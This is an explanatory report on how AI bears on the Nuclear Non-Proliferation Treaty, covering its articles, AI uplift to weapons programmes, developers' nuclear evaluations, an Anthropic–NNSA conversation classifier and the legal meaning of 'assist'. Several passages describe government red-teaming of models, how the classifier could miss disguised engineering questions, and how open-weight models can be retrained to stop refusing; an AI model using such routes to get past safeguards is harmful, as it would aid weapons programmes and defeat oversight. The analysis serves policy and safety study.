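# The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Artificial Intelligence

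## What does the treaty require, and which AI capabilities touch it?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the basis for most international control of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China promise to negotiate disarmament and not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. All other members promise never to acquire them. Every member keeps the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

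The treaty's drafters were thinking of uranium, plutonium and warheads, and none of its eleven articles mentions software. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the 2026 conference of the parties by warning that artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing compound the nuclear threat, Lennon (2026) reported for the UN's news service. According to the speech as published by the United Nations, he also asked delegates to lay the groundwork for the treaty to evolve.

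### How the bargain arose

For a few years after 1945, the United States tried to keep the bomb secret and passed strict laws against sharing nuclear information. The Soviet test of 1949 and the British test of 1952 ended that policy. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a reference work for diplomats, describes what followed. In 1953 President Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" proposal, under which the nuclear powers would help other countries use atomic energy, with an international agency as the intermediary. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in Vienna in 1957. It faced a clear difficulty from the start, because power reactors also produce plutonium, which can be used in bombs. Britain's first nuclear power station, Calder Hall, opened in 1956 and supplied both electricity and material for bombs.

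France tested a nuclear weapon in 1960 and China in 1964, and many observers assumed that any country able to follow would do so. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have the bomb in the 1970s. The Briefing Book lists eleven places that seemed technically equipped to build a bomb within a decade: Australia, Canada, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, India, Israel, South Korea and Taiwan. Only India and, it is almost universally believed, Israel built one. It is hard to say how much of the others' restraint the treaty caused, because American security guarantees covered several of them.

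The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Americans feared that a nuclear-armed ally might drag them into a war they could not control, and the Soviets faced the prospect of several nuclear neighbours. Ireland had been pressing the issue at the UN since 1958. In 1965 the General Assembly set guidelines for a treaty, which should have no loopholes, strike an acceptable balance between the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear states, and be a step towards disarmament. According to *The NPT at 50* (Kimball, 2018), the two superpowers separately introduced identical drafts on 24 August 1967, and the General Assembly endorsed the text on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

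Some countries disliked the balance. American intelligence reported in 1968 that Italy resented the "second-class status" of the non-nuclear countries, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. The complaint has persisted, and it grew stronger in 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely and so gave up the leverage of an expiry date.

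### Who is in and who is outside

The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan are the only UN members that have never joined. India and Pakistan have declared that they have nuclear weapons, and Hiroshima for Peace's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* describes Israel as widely believed to have them. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, has none.

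The treaty's other parties have never agreed on whether North Korea legally left. It joined in 1985, threatened to leave in 1993 and announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003. The United Nations Secretary-General pointed out at the time that no party had ever withdrawn before. North Korea has since carried out six nuclear tests, according to Euronews (2026). The UN's disarmament office still lists its 1985 accession, according to Our World in Data's *Status of countries regarding the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, so the figure of 191 parties includes it. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* gives the number as "190 (191 with North Korea)". In May 2026, while the parties were meeting in New York, North Korea's UN envoy declared that the treaty would not bind his country "under any circumstances whatsoever", according to CP24's *North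 Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026).

### Why the duties differ

A country's duties under the treaty depend on whether it is a nuclear-weapon State, which Article IX defines as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify, and no others can. The treaty treats every other country as a non-nuclear-weapon State, even if it has nuclear weapons, so India, Pakistan and Israel could join only by accepting the duties of states without them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine did so in the 1990s and gave up the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

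The drafters accepted the existing division between the five nuclear-weapon States and everyone else, without claiming that the five deserved their arsenals. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five promised to negotiate disarmament. After the 2026 conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that non-proliferation and disarmament are "two sides of the same coin" and that the nuclear-weapon States are wrong to expect one without the other. The five tend to answer that disarmament depends on security conditions, which leaves them to judge when those conditions have been met.

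### The articles, pillar by pillar

Diplomats divide the treaty into three pillars: non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use. The word "pillar" does not appear in the treaty's text, which UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* reproduces in full.

The first three articles cover non-proliferation. In Article I, each nuclear-weapon State promises not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", a phrase broad enough to cover allies and armed groups. It also promises "not in any way" to assist, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon State to make or acquire them. The drafters never had to consider whether "assist" could cover an AI model or its answers. In Article II, each non-nuclear-weapon State promises not to receive nuclear weapons, not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and not to seek or receive help in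 making them.

To allow outside checks, Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon State to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Safeguards are the IAEA's system of accounting, inspection and analysis. The article does not require nuclear-weapon States to accept them. Its second paragraph bars every party from supplying a non-nuclear-weapon State, for peaceful purposes, with nuclear material or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process or produce the most sensitive kinds, unless safeguards apply to the material.

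The article focuses on fissile material because every nuclear weapon needs it. Fissile material means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and both are hard to make. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons use uranium enriched to around 90 per cent. According to the Briefing Book, going from 0.7 to 13.5 per cent takes as much enrichment work as going from 13.5 to 90 per cent, which is one reason inspectors are so interested in civil enrichment plants.

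Article VI, a single sentence, contains the treaty's disarmament obligation. In it, each party undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. The obligation covers all parties, though only states with arsenals have anything to dismantle. The article sets no deadline, specifies no number of warheads and creates no inspectorate. The United Nations still calls the treaty the only binding multilateral commitment to disarmament by the nuclear-weapon States.

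Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they respect Articles I and II. Parties also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". This undertaking can conflict with Article I, which forbids states to assist a weapons programme, because much of what a reactor engineer needs to know is also useful to a bomb-maker. Negotiators left the parties to manage that overlap case by case, mainly through safeguards.

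Article VIII provides for regular reviews and for amendments, though an amendment needs the consent of all five nuclear-weapon States among many others. Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. In 1968, a State Department analyst warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", then leave the treaty and build a weapon quickly. The three months' notice would be less useful if AI, or anything else, shortened the final steps of building a weapon.

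### The review cycle

The parties meet at a Review Conference, normally every five years, after three sessions of a Preparatory Committee. The conference lasts four weeks and divides its work among three Main Committees, which roughly follow the pillars. The agenda in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' Briefing Book assigns Article VI to the first committee, Article III to the second, Article IV to the third, and Articles I and II to both the first and second. The conference aims to produce a final document that reviews the past five years and sets commitments for the next five. The draft rules for 2026 permitted a two-thirds vote on substance if attempts at consensus failed, but in practice the parties insist on consensus. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, an analysis from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, describes the result as a veto for every state. Its table shows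 that five of the first ten conferences adopted an outcome, counting the extension decisions of 1995. The 2010 conference was the last to agree on a substantive document. The conference of April and May 2026 was the third in a row to fail, and the next is due in 2031.

### The AI capabilities that matter

"AI" covers technologies that have little in common and relate to different parts of the treaty. UNIDIR's *The nuclear–AI nexus* (2026), a pre-conference briefing from the UN's disarmament research institute, uses the treaty's three pillars as its framework. That is a sensible start, but most of the capabilities below fall under more than one pillar.

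Language models are programs, trained on large amounts of text, that answer questions and write computer code. Developers turn them into agents by giving them tools and letting them work through a task in many steps. In late 2026, the strongest models handle many specialist science questions at expert level, and as agents they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, are some months behind. Language models can explain reactor physics or write a program that simulates how neutrons move through a fuel assembly. Both graduate students and weapons programmes might want such help, so this capability bears on Articles I and II and on the exchange of information under Article IV.

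Nuclear engineers test designs in simulation, and a detailed physics code can take days to run. A machine-learning model trained on the code's earlier results can estimate a new result in seconds. As of late 2026, these models still work well close to the cases in their training data and badly far from them. AI agents can now also prepare the codes' inputs, run the batches and sort the outputs. Reactor designers can use these tools to compare thousands of fuel layouts. Weapons laboratories also want faster simulations, for warheads, so Articles II and VI are relevant as well as Article IV.

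Systems that search imagery and sensor data are the most mature of the group. They compare satellite pictures, pick out vehicles and new buildings, and flag odd sensor readings much faster than a human analyst. They are weakest at finding rare things, such as hidden enrichment plants, because they have few examples to learn from. Their obvious use under the treaty is in Article III safeguards, where an inspector could have software go through months of camera footage from a nuclear facility and mark the few minutes worth watching. Armed forces can use similar tools to find an opponent's mobile missiles. This is relevant to disarmament under Article VI, because a state that fears for its missiles has less reason to give any up.

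Decision-support systems combine reports from many sources, summarise them and suggest actions to commanders. Armed forces already use them in conventional war. How far states use them in nuclear command and control (the people, procedures, sensors and communications by which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits orders) is mostly secret. They could help an officer judge, within minutes, whether a satellite's warning of a missile launch is a false alarm. No article of the treaty regulates how a nuclear-weapon State runs its arsenal. The treaty applies less directly here, through Article VI and the preamble, which cites the need to make "every effort to avert the danger" of nuclear war.

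AI also bears on the treaty through the electricity it consumes. Data centres draw power day and night, their demand is still rising fast in late 2026, and large technology companies have signed contracts for nuclear power to supply them. If that demand leads more countries to build reactors, they will do so under Article IV, and every new reactor in a non-nuclear-weapon State will add to the material that the IAEA must safeguard under Article III.

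| AI capability | Example of a nuclear use | Articles it touches | Pillar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models and agents | Explaining reactor physics or writing a neutron simulation | I, II, IV | Non-proliferation; peaceful use |
| Faster design and simulation | Comparing reactor fuel layouts; modelling warheads | II, IV, VI | All three |
| Search of imagery and sensor data | Reviewing camera footage from a safeguarded plant; finding mobile missiles | III, VI | Non-proliferation; disarmament |
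| Decision support for commanders | Judging whether a launch warning is real | VI and the preamble | Disarmament |
| Demand for electricity | New reactors to supply data centres | III, IV | Peaceful use; non-proliferation |

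## Does AI make it easier to build a nuclear weapon?

AI can do some of the work of a nuclear weapons programme, but it cannot supply highly enriched uranium or plutonium. It therefore probably helps a country that has nuclear engineers and factories much more than a terrorist group. There is little public evidence on either point, because the most relevant tests depend on classified information and AI companies publish much less about nuclear weapons than about biological ones.

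Researchers try to measure uplift, which is how much a tool raises a person's or group's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they already had. A chatbot that explains nuclear fission correctly gives no uplift to someone who owns a physics textbook. Letting an engineer finish a month of calculations in a day may give real uplift, but only if those calculations were delaying the programme.

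### What a weapons programme needs

A programme has to acquire knowledge, obtain fissile material, engineer a weapon, buy what it cannot make at home, and hide all of this from inspectors and foreign intelligence services.

Much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon has been public for decades. In the 1960s the American weapons laboratory at Livermore ran the Nth Country Experiment, in which three young physicists with no weapons experience tried to design a bomb from unclassified sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. A language model would have saved them a lot of time in the library. It would have helped less with tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up by handling materials and machines and seldom write down, because language models learn mostly from text.

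To produce fissile material, a state needs either an industrial plant to enrich uranium, or a reactor and a plant to separate plutonium from the spent fuel. Software cannot replace these facilities, though it can help engineers design and run them. The state must then engineer a working device that a missile or aircraft can carry, which takes simulation, precise manufacturing and experiments.

Most programmes have also bought parts abroad, often through middlemen. AI can help buyers find suppliers, translate and handle paperwork, but it can also help exporting governments spot suspicious orders. Similarly, it can help both a state hiding its programme and the inspectors looking for it. The entries in the table below are inferences from what each stage requires, since nobody has published measurements of them.

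| Stage | State with an industrial base | Poor state | Non-state group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Saves specialists time | Partly makes up for missing specialists | Explains what is already public |
| Fissile material | Helps to design and run plants | Helps with planning, but the state still needs plants and skilled staff | Cannot produce it; AI might help to plan a theft |
| Weapon engineering | Speeds up simulation and manufacturing | Helps on paper; workshops and experience remain scarce | Small gain, and only for a crude device |
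| Procurement | Saves time | Possibly a large gain, since it must buy more abroad | Little use without fissile material |
| Concealment | Helps with planning, but also helps inspectors | The same | Not the main obstacle |

### Why fissile material is still the bottleneck

The Manhattan Project spent about four-fifths of its money on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, received about 4 per cent. Libya later bought enrichment equipment and weapon design documents from the network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, but gave up its weapons programme in 2003 without a working enrichment plant.

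In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Case Lackner and Kara (2025) consider a modern nuclear weapon probably beyond any non-state group, but accept that a group might manage to build a crude device with information that is already public. If so, the group lacks nuclear material rather than information, and a better source of information, such as AI, would not help it much. States keep most of that material behind armed guards and fortified barriers. *Research Update* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI developers, also names access to high-quality nuclear material as the main bottleneck.

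These two publications don't count as independent confirmation, because both came out of the same 2025 workshops, which the Forum funded and held with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. AI companies also have an interest in the conclusion that guards and fences matter more than their products. But the argument is much older than chatbots, and Case Lackner and Kara cite a 2006 paper on terrorist bombs to support it.

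A group that cannot make fissile material might try to steal it, so the workshops concentrated on theft and on sabotage of nuclear plants. The experts broadly agreed that AI would help most with choosing a target and planning an attack. Operators and regulators publish a great deal about civil nuclear sites, and until recently an attacker had to find and read this material by hand. The Frontier Model Forum concluded that AI would accelerate existing threats rather than create new ones. Some participants pointed out that older software can also sift large amounts of data. Case Lackner and Kara report that the experts remained unsure how much the newest models add. An attacker would probably still have to get into the best-protected sites physically.

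AI models have become better at breaking into computers since those meetings. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. For judging the risk of nuclear terrorism, such a rating may be more informative than a test of physics knowledge, because a thief has to defeat alarms and access controls before needing any physics. Nuclear operators keep their critical control systems off outside networks and put several barriers around the most sensitive material, so a strong hacking tool would solve only part of the thief's problem.

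### What a capable state could gain

A state can build an enrichment plant, so its main constraints are time, money and the risk of discovery. AI could ease all three. Much of a weapons programme is ordinary engineering, such as writing control software, keeping machines running, checking parts for defects and scheduling thousands of tasks. The Frontier Model Forum lists better prediction of equipment failures among AI's benefits for civil nuclear plants, and a military plant could use the same methods.

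AI's general engineering ability has improved quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers used the company's newest model to design three working electronic devices from scratch and to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. This work was unrelated to nuclear weapons, but a weapons programme employs many electronics and software engineers, and a tool that makes such engineers more productive in other fields would probably do the same there.

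Suppose a nuclear weapons programme takes ten years, with three spent on design, calculation and planning, and seven on building plants and producing material. If AI halves the first part and doesn't change the second, the programme takes eight and a half years. Even a perfect design tool could save no more than three years. To save more, AI would have to speed up construction and production, where concrete, specialised machinery and trained staff limit how fast the work can go.

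A country that already has a civil enrichment plant has done most of the slow work of building a weapon, openly and lawfully, under Article IV. The remaining work would take less time, and design and manufacturing would make up a larger share of it, so the same AI tools would shorten it by a larger fraction. The argument that material is the bottleneck is therefore weakest for these countries, and the treaty's three months' notice of withdrawal also matters most for them.

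Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document published with the model in September, addresses a much more extreme version of this worry. Anthropic watches for models that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, first-rate research teams, and it gives weapons development as one example of where that would be dangerous. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not such a model, because AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own AI progress and the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. Both reasons concern AI research, not how much the model would help a weapons laboratory. The threshold is also so high that a model well short of it could still save a state a year on a weapons programme.

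### Could AI replace missing specialists?

A poor state may lack the experts to use such tools well. No published nuclear study tests whether AI can fill that gap, but the Mythos 5.1 system card describes an analogous exercise in biology. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a language model specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the teams included plant disease specialists. Those teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the others, and the best team without a plant disease specialist beat one of them on every measure. Seven of nine participants rated the task impossible without the model.

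That exercise was small, in another science, and ended with a plan on paper, but it suggests that a model can supply some of the specialised knowledge a team lacks. The same document reports that expert reviewers who probed the model on biological and chemical weapons found errors of scale by a factor of ten or more, as well as figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. A country short of nuclear engineers would often miss such errors, which in a weapons programme can waste months of work or scarce material.

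### What the developers test and publish

Anthropic's policy used to name nuclear weapons. The May 2025 version set thresholds for "Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear" weapons together, and Anthropic promised stronger safeguards once a model crossed them. Anthropic still used that label in February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6 and judged that the model stayed below the next threshold. It justified that judgement with evidence from biology, including tests of knowledge and skill and a trial in which experts using the model still made critical errors. The company added that it had a limited understanding of the people who might misuse the model, "partly because of information access restrictions".

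In the same month, Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy and described the safeguards then in force as mainly about chemical and biological weapons. By September the label had also changed. The Mythos 5.1 card sets two weapons thresholds, one for known chemical and biological weapons and one for novel ones, and its table of contents lists no nuclear chapter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports on the same two thresholds. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) goes through the November model's system card in order and moves straight from biological threats to autonomy.

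OpenAI published more about nuclear risk in 2024 than Anthropic has in its recent system cards. It had nine experts on radiological and nuclear topics question a version of its o1 model that it had not trained to refuse. It also tested o1 on 222 multiple-choice questions and on a harder set of 87 that required expert and tacit knowledge. OpenAI reported that o1 beat the older GPT-4o by 20 per cent on the larger set. The company concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon, but noted that it could not assess some steps because it had used no classified information. The result is also two years old, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger.

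In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework and moved nuclear and radiological risk from the categories it formally tracks to a list of topics for further research. Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, has a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Outsiders can learn little about nuclear risk from a combined result, since a model could approach the threshold on biology alone.

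Classification explains much of this silence. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. A company cannot write a realistic test of a model's weapons knowledge without this information, and a government that has it will not let the company publish it. The Frontier Model Forum found that this restricts every part of an evaluation: working out how harm might occur, designing the tests, and deciding what score should cause alarm. It also found nuclear knowledge harder to test in isolation than biological or chemical knowledge, because much of the danger depends on getting past a facility's security.

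The public evidence is better for biology than for nuclear weapons. In one trial for Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave 20 molecular biologists with doctorates up to 20 hours over three days to write plans for novel laboratory work. One group had the model and the other had only the internet. The group with the model scored about twice as high, although the graders did not broadly judge any single plan likely to succeed. No government or institute appears to have published a comparable nuclear trial in 2025 or 2026. The public record on nuclear weapons consists mostly of expert discussion, such as the Vienna workshops and the February 2026 roundtable summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

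So outsiders cannot tell whether a model scored low on a secret evaluation of nuclear risk or was never given one. Governments may know more. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the American arsenal, began assessing Anthropic's models in April 2024 and was still doing so in August 2025. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has published the results.

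### The nuclear classifier

More is public about a filter their cooperation produced. In August 2025 Anthropic described a classifier it had built with the NNSA and the national laboratories. The program sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. NNSA staff first spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment to see what information they could extract. They then wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish work on a weapon from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The government set the list's classification level low enough for Anthropic to use it, and kept other information secret.

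Anthropic could not share its customers' private conversations with the government, and the NNSA could not share secret material with Anthropic, so they tested the classifier on invented examples. Anthropic generated the test prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*, and the NNSA checked that the classifier's scores matched the right labels. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct overall.

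The classifier raised no false alarms, so every mistake was a concerning prompt that it missed. Mistakes made up 3.8 per cent of all prompts and 5.2 per cent of the concerning ones, so about 73 per cent of the prompts must have been concerning. In a set of about 300, that means about 220 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 80 harmless ones. The absence of false alarms on 80 harmless prompts is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

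In real use the proportions are reversed, since almost every conversation is harmless. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is a genuine attempt to get help with a weapon, and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. It would then raise about 100 false alarms for each genuine case. Companies also struggle to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone trying to build a bomb, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

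When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of its live traffic, it flagged people who were only discussing the news during a period of tension in the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged the company's own testers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and did not know it was running. Anthropic took this as a sign that the classifier works outside the laboratory. That is a fair reading, though deliberately alarming prompts are easier to detect than those of an engineer trying to make his questions look routine.

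These numbers measure how well the classifier recognises concerning conversations, not uplift, which is how much the model would help a weapons designer. The classifier could score well whether the model would have given a great deal of help or none. The classifier also depends on the conversation looking nuclear, and an engineer in a weapons programme could ask for help with a production schedule or with control software for a machine without saying what the work is for.

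### Why open-weight models limit the filters

Anthropic's classifier works because users reach Claude through computers that the company controls. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own computers, where no company sees the conversation, and can leave out any separate filter the developer supplied. They can also train the model further until it stops refusing. Once others have copies, the developer cannot recall them. Whether publishing such a model could ever count as forbidden assistance under Article I is a separate question.

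If open-weight models stay only some months behind the best closed ones, unmonitored models will fairly soon be able to give the same nuclear help that monitored ones can give today. A government with a secret programme would have good reason to use the slightly weaker open model anyway, to avoid describing its work to an American company that cooperates with the NNSA. Company filters therefore work better against individuals and small groups, who mostly have no fissile material, than against states, which are the most likely to obtain it.

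A developer could instead remove dangerous material from a model's training data, so that the protection remains when the model is copied or run elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum mentions this option but considers its effectiveness an open research question. Filtering would be especially awkward in the nuclear field, because reactors and weapons share physics that a model needs to be useful to civil nuclear engineers. It would also not prevent a model from giving general engineering help, from which a state has most to gain.

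### Has a new route to the bomb appeared?

In February 2024, the nuclear policy scholar Heather Williams wrote in *The nuclear order and emerging technologies* that AI and other new technologies could create new pathways for proliferation, "although this has not yet been realised". Her example was additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, which might make a weapon easier to acquire. She also noted that such advances were reaching developing countries, including some that might want the option of building a bomb later.

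Her judgement still fits the public record, which as of December 2026 contains no case of a state or group using AI to produce fissile material or a nuclear weapon. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because weapons programmes take years, governments hide them, and capable AI agents are very recent. Even if a programme used AI successfully, outsiders might see only that it moved a little faster, and with fewer specialists, than intelligence agencies had expected.

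AI tools have changed a great deal since she wrote. In 2024 companies were testing whether a chatbot could answer nuclear questions, and by late 2026 a weapons programme could give AI agents much of its coding and some of its design work. These tools have not removed the need for fissile material. But they may well have shortened the time it takes to build a weapon for countries that can already make the material, which would give inspectors at those countries' enrichment and reprocessing plants less time to raise the alarm.

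## Do the bans on transfer and assistance cover AI models and advice?

Articles I and II cover some help given through AI models, but they leave large gaps. A nuclear-weapon State that deliberately used a model to help a country without nuclear weapons design a bomb would break Article I. If a private company sold the same model to the public, its government would usually not be in breach, because the treaty binds states, not companies. No court or Review Conference has ruled on these questions. The treaty has no procedure for deciding whether a party has broken it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), so in practice each government interprets the articles for itself.

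### What the two articles forbid

Article I's ban on transfer applies to any recipient, including a company. Its ban on assistance covers far more kinds of conduct, but only when the assistance goes to a non-nuclear-weapon State.

An AI model is not a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device, so giving someone a model is not a transfer banned by Article I, even if the model can explain warhead design. The ban on assistance is therefore the part of the article that matters most for models and their answers.

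Article II forbids non-nuclear-weapon States from seeking or receiving help in making nuclear weapons, but it does not limit the help they may give others. Few of these States had much help to offer in 1968, which may be why the drafters did not include such a limit.

### How lawyers interpret an old treaty

The standard rules for interpreting treaties come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. The convention postdates the NPT, and the United States never ratified it, but international courts treat its rules on interpretation as customary law, which binds all states. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot*, Hood (2025) applies these rules to Articles I and II in a study of nuclear sharing, the practice by which the United States and Russia station nuclear weapons in allied countries.

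An interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter also considers later agreements among the parties and consistent practice that shows they agree. If the meaning is still unclear, the interpreter may consult the drafting history, but only papers that show a shared understanding among the negotiators.

This last condition is hard to meet for Articles I and II because much of the evidence about them comes from the United States. Hood found that the United States deliberately kept its interpretation of the two articles from the public until eight days after the treaty opened for signature, by which time 56 states had signed. A Swedish diplomat confirmed in 1999 that his country had signed without knowing the American interpretation.

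The words of a treaty can also come to cover new things, which lawyers call evolutive interpretation. In 2009 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) considered an 1858 treaty that let Costa Rica use a Nicaraguan river for "comercio". Nicaragua argued that the word meant only trade in goods, as it had in 1858. The court held that it also covered carrying tourists, because states that put a general word into a treaty of unlimited duration must expect its meaning to develop. "Assist" is just as general, and the NPT has had no expiry date since 1995, so a government could not excuse itself on the ground that chatbots did not exist in 1968. This method can bring new means of assistance under the existing ban, but it cannot make companies parties to the treaty or extend the ban on assisting states to cover assistance to individuals.

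### Is advice assistance?

Article I forbids assisting "in any way", which in ordinary language includes advice. The drafting history supports this reading. In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously called for a treaty under which states with nuclear weapons would refrain from "transmitting the information necessary for their manufacture". An AI model's instructions for designing a warhead would be such information.

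It is harder to say how closely the help must relate to a weapon. On a broad reading, a state assists a weapons programme whenever it makes the programme's work easier, even by debugging the laboratory's accounting software. On a narrow reading, only help with the weapon itself counts. The broad reading fits the words "in any way" and the General Assembly's demand for a treaty without loopholes. The narrow one fits Article IV, under which parties are to exchange nuclear information as fully as possible. Henri Eschauzier, the Dutch delegate, took a very permissive view in May 1968, though he spoke only for his own delegation. According to slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), he argued that suppliers could not withhold knowledge or equipment until it was "clearly established" that the buyer would use it for weapons.

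Scholars also disagree about the treaty's purpose, which affects how to resolve such doubts. The law professor Daniel Joyner argued in a 2011 book that non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use are equal purposes. Norman Wulf, who led the American delegation to the 2000 Review Conference, replied in *Misinterpreting the NPT*, published in Arms Control Today, that non-proliferation comes first. He pointed to the treaty's title and the firm wording of Articles I and II. Wulf has the better argument where the purposes conflict, because Article IV protects peaceful use only "in conformity with" those two articles. Joyner's view still counts against the broadest reading of "assist", which would make much ordinary scientific exchange unlawful.

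Calculations for an implosion bomb would therefore count as assistance on either reading, while help with accounting software would count only on the broader one. Much of what AI could offer a weapons programme falls between these two examples, such as control software for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Whether providing that software counts as assistance depends largely on what the recipient wants the centrifuges for.

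### When does manufacturing begin?

AI is most useful for design and simulation, which come before construction, so it matters when "manufacture" begins under Article II. The best-known answer comes from William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who told the Senate on 10 July 1968 what American officials had said when asked about the word during the negotiations. He said no complete definition was possible, but facts showing that an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive "would tend to show non-compliance". He gave two examples of manufacture: building a prototype and producing components that have no use except in a nuclear explosive. Enriching uranium for a peaceful programme, he said, would be lawful under safeguards.

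Under Foster's test, a government that had AI agents simulate a complete warhead might breach Article II before it machined any metal, since such a simulation has hardly any purpose other than building a weapon. A narrower reading limits "manufacture" to making a physical object. Supporters of that reading can point out that the treaty's negotiators did not accept a Soviet proposal to ban "preparation for manufacture" as well (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). They can also cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which expressly banned computer models of nuclear explosions. That clause would have been less necessary if Article II had clearly covered such models already.

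Foster's words carry some authority. In *What Does Article IV Mean?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008), the physicist James Acton writes that the negotiators eventually agreed on the purpose test, and cites the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat's view that nobody has challenged it. Acton found the passage on enrichment in Mohamed Shaker's 1980 history of the treaty, still the fullest account of the negotiations. Under the Vienna Convention's standard, though, an American reply counts only if all the negotiators knew of it and agreed with it, which Foster's statement alone does not establish.

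The State Department applied the purpose test in 2005 and found that Iran had violated Article II. It listed warning signs of a weapons purpose, such as undeclared facilities, front companies, false paperwork and a nuclear programme that makes little economic sense. In *Dumbing-Down Iranian Compliance Analysis* (2010), the former American official Christopher Ford defended the list and criticised the Obama administration for dropping it. Others would let states do whatever the treaty does not clearly prohibit. *Misinterpreting the NPT*, a Hudson Institute reply to Joyner, attributes this view to his book, at least for enrichment and reprocessing. Acton objects to the purpose test on more practical grounds, arguing that nobody can determine another government's intent.

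AI could make intent harder to detect in some cases and easier in others. Nearly all the signs on the 2005 list involve buildings, purchases or dealings with inspectors, and a state that designed a weapon with an open-weight model in an ordinary data centre would show few of them. Ford also remarked that investigators almost never find a memorandum ordering officials to build the bomb. If the state's engineers used a commercial chatbot instead of an open-weight model, the company's records of their questions might be almost as clear evidence of intent as such a memorandum.

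### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

In 2001, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted the articles that lawyers use to decide when a state is responsible for a company's conduct. The articles apply equally to wrongful acts that involve AI, according to Alternatives Humanitaires (2026). A state is responsible for the conduct of its own officials and of companies that exercise public powers under its law. It is also responsible for what a company does on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for company conduct that it later adopts as its own. Owning shares in a company, or being its largest customer, is not enough to make a state responsible.

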